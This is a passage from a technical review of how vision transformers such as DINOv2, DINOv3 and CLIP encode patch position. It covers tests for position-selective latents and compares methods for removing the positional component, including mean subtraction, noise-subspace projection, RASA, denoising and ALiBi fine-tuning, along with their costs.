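Swapping latents between mirrored columns would be a gentler test than scattering them at random, because neighbouring patches would still have neighbouring locations. For RoPE, Mannes and colleagues compared cancelling all the rotations with giving each patch the rotation of a random location. The Base-size classifier's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 38.8% with no rotations and to about 34% with scrambled ones. Unfamiliar angles are therefore unlikely to explain the loss, although both edits still produce unfamiliar combinations of content and location.

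### Latents that combine content and place

Some latents respond to content only in certain places. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes one that fires on the left side of objects. Position-selective latents in the first layer feed a broader latent in the next, which contributes to this one. The left-side latent could represent the left side of an object wherever the object is, or it could respond more strongly when the object is in the left half of the image.

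In early blocks, shuffling can measure such combinations. Over many shuffles, every content appears equally often in every slot, so the variance of a latent's activation is the sum of a location effect, a content effect and an interaction between them. Suppose half the patches show sky, and a latent's activation is 1 on sky in the top half of the grid and 0 everywhere else. Its total variance is 0.1875. The two location means, 0.5 and 0, have a variance of 0.0625, and so do the two content means. The interaction is the remaining 0.0625, so each part accounts for a third of the total. If the latent instead added 0.5 for sky and 0.5 for the top half, the interaction would be zero.

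### Moving the content

Late layers require a test that keeps objects whole, such as a translation test, which moves the content by a fixed number of patches and checks whether the latent's activation moves with it. The shift should be a whole number of patches, because a fractional shift changes which pixels each patch contains. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) identifies the patch grid as a source of instability under small translations. Bruintjes and van Gemert consider the grid a confound when researchers measure position bias by how shifts affect accuracy, since a shift of exactly one patch width yields identical patches, but identical patches are an advantage when testing a latent.

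Shi and colleagues moved the content by taking two overlapping crops of the same photograph. Wang (2026), in *When Position Favors the Wrong Part*, placed a smaller copy of the photograph on a blank canvas of 60 by 60 patches and moved it sideways by one patch or by twelve. This keeps all the content in view but adds an empty border. Pawlowsky and colleagues used a wrapped shift in their segmentation test. It creates a seam where opposite edges of the image meet, but the scores didn't change for the version of DINOv2 without positional encoding or for the ALiBi version, so the seam itself did little harm there.

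Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, applied a translation test to SAE latents in the final layer of CLIP. For each latent, they took two crops, one patch apart diagonally, of each of its five most strongly activating images and compared its activation over the patches the crops shared. Their contextual dependency score is the average distance that activation has to move to turn one map into the other, divided by the diagonal of the shared grid. They interpret a low score as a sign that the latent responds to local content, and a high score as a sign that it depends on wider context. The high-scoring latents were most active on high-norm tokens, whose locations changed unpredictably between crops.

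This score would misclassify many position-selective latents. A latent tied to one interior cell of the grid moves exactly one patch diagonally relative to the content. In the Base-size CLIP model, the shared grid is 13 by 13, so the latent's score is √2 / (13√2), or about 0.08. That is below the cutoff of 0.14, so the latent would be classified as responding to local content. The direction of movement distinguishes the two cases, because a content latent stays on the same content in both crops, while a location latent moves relative to the content in the same direction and by the same amount in every image. Larger shifts would make the difference easier to see.

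### Mirroring the image or the position code

A flip test moves every patch to the mirrored column. Wang applies it to whole tokens instead of latents. If F(p) is the token at p and F̃(p) is the token for the same point after the image has been mirrored, then

E = (F + F̃) / 2

O = (F − F̃) / 2

The even part, E, stays the same when the image is mirrored, and the odd part, O, changes sign. O contains information about the patch's horizontal location, but it can also contain content that changes under reflection, such as the difference between an animal's left and right eye.

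To separate location from content, Wang compares the token for a body part in one photograph, such as a left eye, with the tokens for the left and right eyes in a second photograph. In some pairs the correct eye is on the same side of the animal's bounding box in both photographs, and in others it has changed sides. The odd component of DINOv2's tokens favoured the correct body part in 86.66% of cases when location agreed and in 19.63% when it conflicted. A signal that depended only on which body part it was would be equally accurate in both cases. In MARCO, a version of DINOv2 adapted for matching points between objects, accuracy was 95.27% when location agreed and 86.16% when it conflicted.

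DINOv2's result is strong evidence that its odd part doesn't reliably distinguish left and right body parts. It is weaker evidence that the signal is purely positional, because a body part often changes sides of the image when the animal faces the other way, which also changes how the body part looks.

Mirroring only the positional signal avoids that problem. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models whether one object was to the left or right of another. They left every pixel in place but gave each patch the position code of its mirrored column. In three models, the answer matched the one for an actually flipped image on 84.3–93.2% of questions.

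With only two possible answers, general disruption can also produce a match. In a further test, the share of answers that changed was 18.9 to 31.0 percentage points higher when random permutations of the position code reversed the order of the two objects than when they kept it. Many answers changed even when the order stayed the same, so both location and disruption affected the answers.

The same edit could help identify mixed latents. The table shows where four idealised latents would fire if a dog started in the left half of the image. "Left end" means the end of the dog nearer the image's left edge.

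| Change | Latent for the left half | Latent for dogs | Latent for dogs in the left half | Latent for the left side of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Left half | Whole dog | Whole dog | Dog's left end |
| Dog moved to the right half | Left half | Whole dog | Nowhere | Dog's left end |
| Image mirrored | Left half | Whole dog | Nowhere | Dog's left end |
| Only the position code mirrored | Right half | Whole dog | Nowhere | Dog's right end |

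Real latents will rarely match a column exactly. A latent that fires wherever the dog is placed, but half as strongly when the dog is on the right, depends on both content and location. Testing the dog at several positions would show how the latent's response changes across the image.

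## Can the positional component be removed, and at what cost?

The average location signal is easy to remove from patch tokens, but removing all location information is much harder. Subtracting an average or projecting out some directions can also remove image content, and after zeroing a few channels, location can still be decoded almost as well as before. Fine-tuning with a different positional encoding removes far more, but it produces a different network. Matching objects across photographs generally improves without the positional component, but removing it discards information that is useful for other tasks.

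### Subtracting the mean at each location

The simplest method averages the tokens of many images at each grid location and subtracts that average from every token there. This removes both m and a(p), leaving the content residual c(x, p). Each layer and image size needs its own averages.

The subtraction guarantees the chance-level result that *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* reports for linear probes on these residuals. Let a linear probe with weights W and offset b predict the location p, and let L be its loss. The usual losses, including squared error and cross-entropy, are convex, so the average loss over a set of tokens is never lower than the loss on their average. Because c(x, p) averages to zero over images at every location,

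mean over images of L(W c(x, p) + b, p) ≥ L(b, p)

The right-hand side is the loss of a probe that ignores the token. No weights achieve a lower loss, so training does not push W away from zero, and the probe scores at chance. On new images the averages differ slightly from zero, but only because of sampling error.

The residual can still contain location in other forms. Suppose one of its channels is 1 or −1 with equal probability in the left half of the grid, and 3 or −3 with equal probability in the right half. The channel's mean is zero everywhere, so a linear probe fails, but squaring the channel separates the two halves perfectly. Real tokens could differ in spread in this way, because objects tend to be near the centre of a photograph and the content there probably varies more. A chance-level score from a non-linear classifier would therefore be better evidence that location is gone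 than the same score from a linear probe.

Subtracting the average at each location can create a dependence on location. Suppose a direction has the value 1 on sky and 0 on everything else, wherever the patch is. If 60% of photographs show sky at a location near the top and 5% at one near the bottom, subtraction lowers the values by 0.6 at the top location and 0.05 at the bottom one. Two identical patches of sky at these locations then have values of 0.4 and 0.95. Averages from noise images or images with shuffled patches avoid this problem, but the network may process such images differently from photographs.

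Comparisons between images at a single location are valid whether or not the positional component is removed. Removing it shifts every token at that location by the same vector, so the differences between images stay the same.

### Projecting out a subspace estimated from noise

Cuttano and colleagues developed their method to suppress DINOv3's false matches between patches at the same location in different photographs. They find these matches by mapping the dot product between a marked object or point in one image and every patch token in another. The false matches appear on the map as highlights at the coordinates of the original mark.

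To correct this, they collect the network's patch tokens for an image of random noise in a matrix N, with one row per patch. Singular value decomposition gives

N = U Σ Vᵀ

The first s columns of V form a matrix B, whose columns are perpendicular directions of length one. For each token t, written as a row, the corrected token is

t̃ = t (I − B Bᵀ)

This removes the part of the token that lies along those s directions. If their span contains a(p) for every location, the term a(p) · a(q) disappears from the dot product between tokens of different images, and patches in the same place lose the advantage it gave them. The matrix needs to be computed only once per network, so the correction adds one matrix multiplication per image.

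Cuttano and colleagues tested the correction on SPair-71k, a benchmark for finding the same point, such as an ear, on two different objects. The table gives the percentage of predicted points within a normalised distance of 0.05 or 0.20 of the true point.

| Model | 0.05, original | 0.05, corrected | 0.20, original | 0.20, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 Small | 26.8 | 27.9 | 59.8 | 62.6 |
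| DINOv3 Base | 29.2 | 32.3 | 59.8 | 66.4 |
| DINOv3 Large | 32.7 | 33.6 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| DINOv2 | 34.4 | 34.7 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

The DINOv3 models gain more at the looser threshold. This fits the false-match explanation, because a match to the wrong part of the image is a large error, and fixing it can count at the looser threshold even if the new point is slightly off. The correction brings the Base model roughly level with unedited DINOv2 at 0.20, but not at 0.05.

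The correction also improved segmentation of an object in a new image from one annotated example, raising mIoU on COCO photographs from 54.5 to 57.6. Averaging tokens over flipped and warped copies of each image gave 55.7 with four copies and 56.5 with twelve, but each copy requires its own pass through the network.

### What the removed directions contain

As s increases, the segmentation gain levels off and eventually reverses, because the projection starts to remove directions needed for segmentation. Cuttano and colleagues chose s = 500, which removes almost half of the 1,024 dimensions of a token in the Large model. Tokens in the Small model have only 384 dimensions, so s must be lower there.

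Location seems to need far fewer than 500 directions, since the team's plots of noise and flat textures suggest that the positional signal occupies only a few dimensions. Each noise token also contains the network's response to the random pixels in that patch, and decomposing a single image cannot separate this response from a(p). Most of the 500 directions may therefore describe how the network processes noise. Averaging the tokens at each location over many noise images before the decomposition would isolate the positional part better.

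Cuttano and colleagues conclude that the removed directions contain no meaningful semantic information. As support, they report a test that keeps only the leading principal components of the tokens. With 32 components, point-matching accuracy at a threshold of 0.10 was 7.8 percentage points higher for the corrected tokens than for the original ones. The gap narrowed to 2.8 percentage points with more components. The correction evidently removes variation that doesn't help matching.

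The removed directions may still contain content. Removing 500 random directions out of 1,024 would shrink all dot products by roughly the same factor and leave most rankings similar, even though every removed direction contained some content. A comparison with removing a random subspace of the same size is missing. The removed directions could also contain information that other tasks need but matching doesn't.

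### Does the projection also remove the shared mean?

The decomposition starts from uncentred noise tokens, so the projection probably removes their mean as well. If μ is the mean of the n noise tokens, the columns of V are the eigenvectors of

NᵀN = n μᵀμ + Σ (t − μ)ᵀ(t − μ)

where the sum is over the noise tokens. If μ is long compared with the variation around it, the first column of V points almost exactly along μ. With 500 columns, the subspace should contain nearly all of μ in any case. How much this matters for photographs depends on how closely μ resembles their overall mean, m.

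Removing m can change which points match. Write the token of the marked point as m + v and a candidate in the other image as m + w. Their dot product is

‖m‖² + m · v + m · w + v · w

The first two terms are the same for all candidates, but m · w favours some candidates whatever the marked point shows. The mean also changes the tokens' lengths, which affects cosine similarity. Part of the gain on SPair-71k could therefore come from removing m and have nothing to do with location.

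Two observations suggest this isn't the whole explanation. The false highlights at the marked point's coordinates become much weaker after the correction, and m cannot have caused them because it is the same at every location. DINOv2 also gained only 0.3 points from the same procedure, though removing a large shared mean should have helped it too. Removing μ alone, and then repeating the full method with centred noise tokens, would measure the two effects separately.

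### RASA

Venkataramanan and colleagues search for positional directions by trying to predict location. Their method, RASA (removal of absolute spatial attributes), is the last step in building the Franca model and leaves the rest of the network frozen. It works in rounds:

1. Train a linear layer followed by a sigmoid to predict each patch's row and column, both scaled from 0 to 1, from its token.
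2. Turn the layer's two weight vectors into perpendicular directions of length one, u_r and u_c.
3. Remove the token's components along both directions:

t′ = t − (t · u_r) u_r − (t · u_c) u_c

4. Repeat with the edited tokens until the prediction error stops changing.

The team used eight rounds, which remove at most 16 directions. Each round is a matrix multiplication, so the product of all eight can be folded into the final layer's weights without slowing the model.

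The measured benefits are small. When each patch took its label from the most similar patches in a training set, RASA raised the Base-size Franca's mIoU from 76.2 to 76.7 on Pascal VOC and from 35.0 to 35.3 on ADE20K, a collection of varied scenes. Changing only RASA's learning rate moved the ADE20K score between 34.7 and 35.3, so a gain of 0.3 is within the range that tuning produces. When a trained linear layer assigned the labels, the scores stayed at 89.4 on Pascal VOC and 46.0 on ADE20K. This is unsurprising, because a linear layer can already give the positional directions no weight, while a similarity search uses every direction.

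RASA can also miss location signals that are symmetric about the centre of the image. A channel that rises evenly from the centre to the edges is uncorrelated with both row and column, so it doesn't help the linear layer predict either, and RASA leaves it in place. Pawlowsky and colleagues found channels of roughly this kind in DINOv2. Training the layer to also predict distance from the centre would catch them.

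### Denoising and zeroing channels

In *Denoising Vision Transformers*, one of the earliest works on the problem, Yang and colleagues separate position from content by moving the image under the grid. They take many random crops of a photograph, some of them flipped, and run each through the network. Content should move with the photograph, while a positional pattern should stay fixed to the grid. For each photograph, they fit

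token ≈ F(place in the photograph) + G(place in the grid) + Δ

where F and G are small neural networks and Δ is a remainder that a penalty keeps small. They then train a single transformer block, the denoiser, to predict F directly from the original tokens. It learns from 10,000 photographs and works on new images without any further fitting.

In a Base-size DINOv2, the denoiser raised mIoU from 83.6 to 84.8 on Pascal VOC and from 47.3 to 48.7 on ADE20K. Some of the benefit comes from combining crops rather than from removing position. In a separate nearest-neighbour test of the first stage, the original tokens scored 65.4 and the full method scored 70.9. A version that only combined the crops, without G or Δ, scored 67.8, so combining crops accounts for about 44% of the gain in that test.

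Pawlowsky and colleagues later found that patch location was still easy to decode after denoising. The table uses their linear probe for patch coordinates to compare the denoiser with two other edits of DINOv2-S.

| Version of DINOv2-S | R² on micrographs | R² on random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Four most positional channels zeroed | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Denoised | 0.80 | 0.83 |
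| Fine-tuned with ALiBi | −0.06 | −0.91 |

The small changes in R² somewhat understate the effect of zeroing and denoising. If each channel contains the coordinate plus independent noise, the channels' signal-to-noise ratios add up to R² / (1 − R²). This total is 6.1 for the original model, 5.3 with the four channels zeroed and 4.0 after denoising. Under this assumption, the four channels held about 15% of the location signal and the denoiser removed about 35%. Location is spread so widely across the other channels that a probe can still predict it accurately.

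The denoiser reduced the left–right signal but emphasised the up–down one, possibly because of how the training crops were flipped. In an unflipped crop, the left side of the grid shows the left side of the crop, so a steady change across the grid looks much like a steady change across the photograph, and the fit can assign some of the grid's change to F. Mirroring a crop reverses the photograph's change relative to the grid's, which allows the fit to separate the two. If the crops were flipped only left–right, as is common for photographs, the vertical signal would have stayed ambiguous.

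### Fine-tuning with ALiBi

Pawlowsky and colleagues removed much more of the location signal by changing how the network receives position. They set DINOv2's learned position embeddings to zero, added ALiBi's distance penalty to every attention layer, and then trained the network to reproduce the original DINOv2 tokens on ordinary photographs. Those tokens contain the positional component, but the new encoding gives the network little means of reproducing it. They also zeroed the four most positional channels during training, which reduced how much weak location signals returned.

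The same treatment lowered DINOv3's R² on micrographs from 0.97 to −0.31. A negative value doesn't mean that the network represents location in reverse.

Fine-tuning could have damaged the tokens enough to remove location information under any position encoding. To check this, the team repeated the training with fixed sinusoidal position embeddings, and this version relearned the original bias. Removing the location information therefore depended on the change of encoding.

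The new model kept most of its usefulness for segmentation. Linear probes on ADE20K scored between 0.235 and 0.240 for the original DINOv2, the ALiBi version and a version with no positional encoding. All three scores are low because the team trained the probes only briefly. The similar score without any encoding suggests that this benchmark hardly tests position, so these results don't show that other tasks can do without it.

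The drawback is clearer with large objects. The team enlarged a photograph of a dog from 518 to 1,246 pixels per side, making it 89 patches across instead of 37. The original DINOv2 and DINOv3 still gave similar tokens to all the patches on the dog's head. The tokens from the ALiBi version depended more on local colour and texture, and the version without positional encoding was worse still. Leaving the distances in the ALiBi penalty unnormalised reduces this problem but increases the positional bias. The ALiBi version also needs 765 MB of memory instead of 240 MB for an image of 1,500 by 1,500 pixels.

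### When position is worth keeping

Scrambling a network's positional latents lowers its accuracy, which confirms that it needs position to interpret an image. The output edits in this section, including RASA, are applied only after the network has used position to compute its tokens. A good score after such an edit therefore shows that the downstream task can be done without the positional component, but not that the network could have interpreted the image without it.

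Removing the positional component can be the best choice for one step of a task but not for another. Cuttano and colleagues use corrected tokens to find an object in a new image, but use the original tokens to divide that image into regions and decide which regions belong together. Nearby patches often belong to the same object, so a location signal can help with grouping. Adding similarity between the original tokens to similarity between the corrected ones raised mIoU on COCO from 54.6 to 57.6. Some of this gain may come from comparing regions within one image rather than from the positional component, since the team reports no version that uses corrected tokens for both comparisons. In uniform micrographs, where the original tokens can cluster by location, using them would probably make the grouping worse.

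*DINO-KNN* directly tests the same projection on different kinds of images. The method labels each patch by a vote among the most similar patches in a few annotated images. The table gives its average mIoU on four natural-image datasets and four medical ones.

| Images | Annotated examples | Original tokens | Corrected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1 | 40.3 | 44.3 |
| Natural | 5 | 53.2 | 56.7 |
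| Medical | 1 | 30.1 | 31.3 |
| Medical | 5 | 43.0 | 43.7 |

With five examples, the benefit disappeared on the three ultrasound datasets. *DINO-KNN* attributes this to their fixed layout, since organs appear in similar places in every scan and their location helps to identify them. In tests by Cuttano and colleagues, however, the correction raised the score of another DINOv3-based method from 56.1 to 60.0 on chest X-rays, which also have a regular layout, so the effect probably depends on the method that uses the tokens as well as on the images.

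Denoising has mixed effects on depth estimation, a task where position should help. Yang and colleagues found that it lowered the percentage of pixels with approximately correct depth from 72.2 to 71.4 in DeiT-III, a supervised classifier, but raised it from 86.9 to 87.6 in DINOv2 and from 63.7 to 68.5 in EVA02. We can infer little from these results about how much full removal would hurt depth estimation, because location remains easy to read from denoised DINOv2 tokens.

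Mizrahi, Zaretzky and colleagues (2026) argue in *ElasticDino* that removing positional information entirely would severely weaken a model's ability to represent spatial relations between objects, although they don't test this claim. Their method sharpens DINO's coarse grid of tokens into a detailed map by shifting where each point takes its values from. It reduces the visible positional patterns in plain regions, but a simple probe can still recover coordinates from the map. The artifacts that spoil a map can therefore be treated as a separate problem from the location information that a later task needs.

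Another option is to remove location from the tokens and supply coordinates as separate inputs. Pawlowsky and colleagues suggest this for layered materials and fixed experimental set-ups, where location is real evidence. Separate coordinates also make a classifier easier to check, because one can delete them and measure the change in accuracy.

### Cleaning tokens is not explaining the network

Someone who wants better matches can choose an edit by its score on held-out images. It doesn't matter much whether the removed directions were purely positional, as long as the held-out images resemble those the system will encounter. Removing half the directions in DINOv3 can be a good decision by that standard.

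Someone who wants to explain DINOv3 has a different problem, because the network does not compute the edited tokens. If a later layer reads a direction w from the token, the value it receives includes w · a(p). An analysis of c(x, p) alone omits this term, even if it determines what the layer does. An SAE trained on corrected tokens could have fewer position-selective latents and be easier to label, yet describe the network less completely. The ALiBi version differs even more from the original because its attention layers compute something different. A latent found in it is evidence about that model and needs a separate test in DINOv2.

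Subtraction can still be useful for explanation if the analyst keeps what it removes. One could train an SAE on c(x, p) and then add the known terms back to its reconstruction ĉ(x, p):

f̂(x, p) = m + a(p) + ĉ(x, p)

The SAE would no longer need latents for the average location signal, but the full reconstruction would still include it. The analyst could run the rest of the network on f̂(x, p), then replace a(p) with another location's vector and measure how the output changes. Interactions between content and position would remain in the SAE's latents, and an a(p) estimated from photographs would include some scene layout.

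A projection removes f(x, p) B Bᵀ, which differs from image to image, so a fixed map cannot replace it. The analyst would have to store this removed part for every token and explain it too. Cuttano and colleagues remove 500 directions, so the part to be explained would span almost half of the token space.
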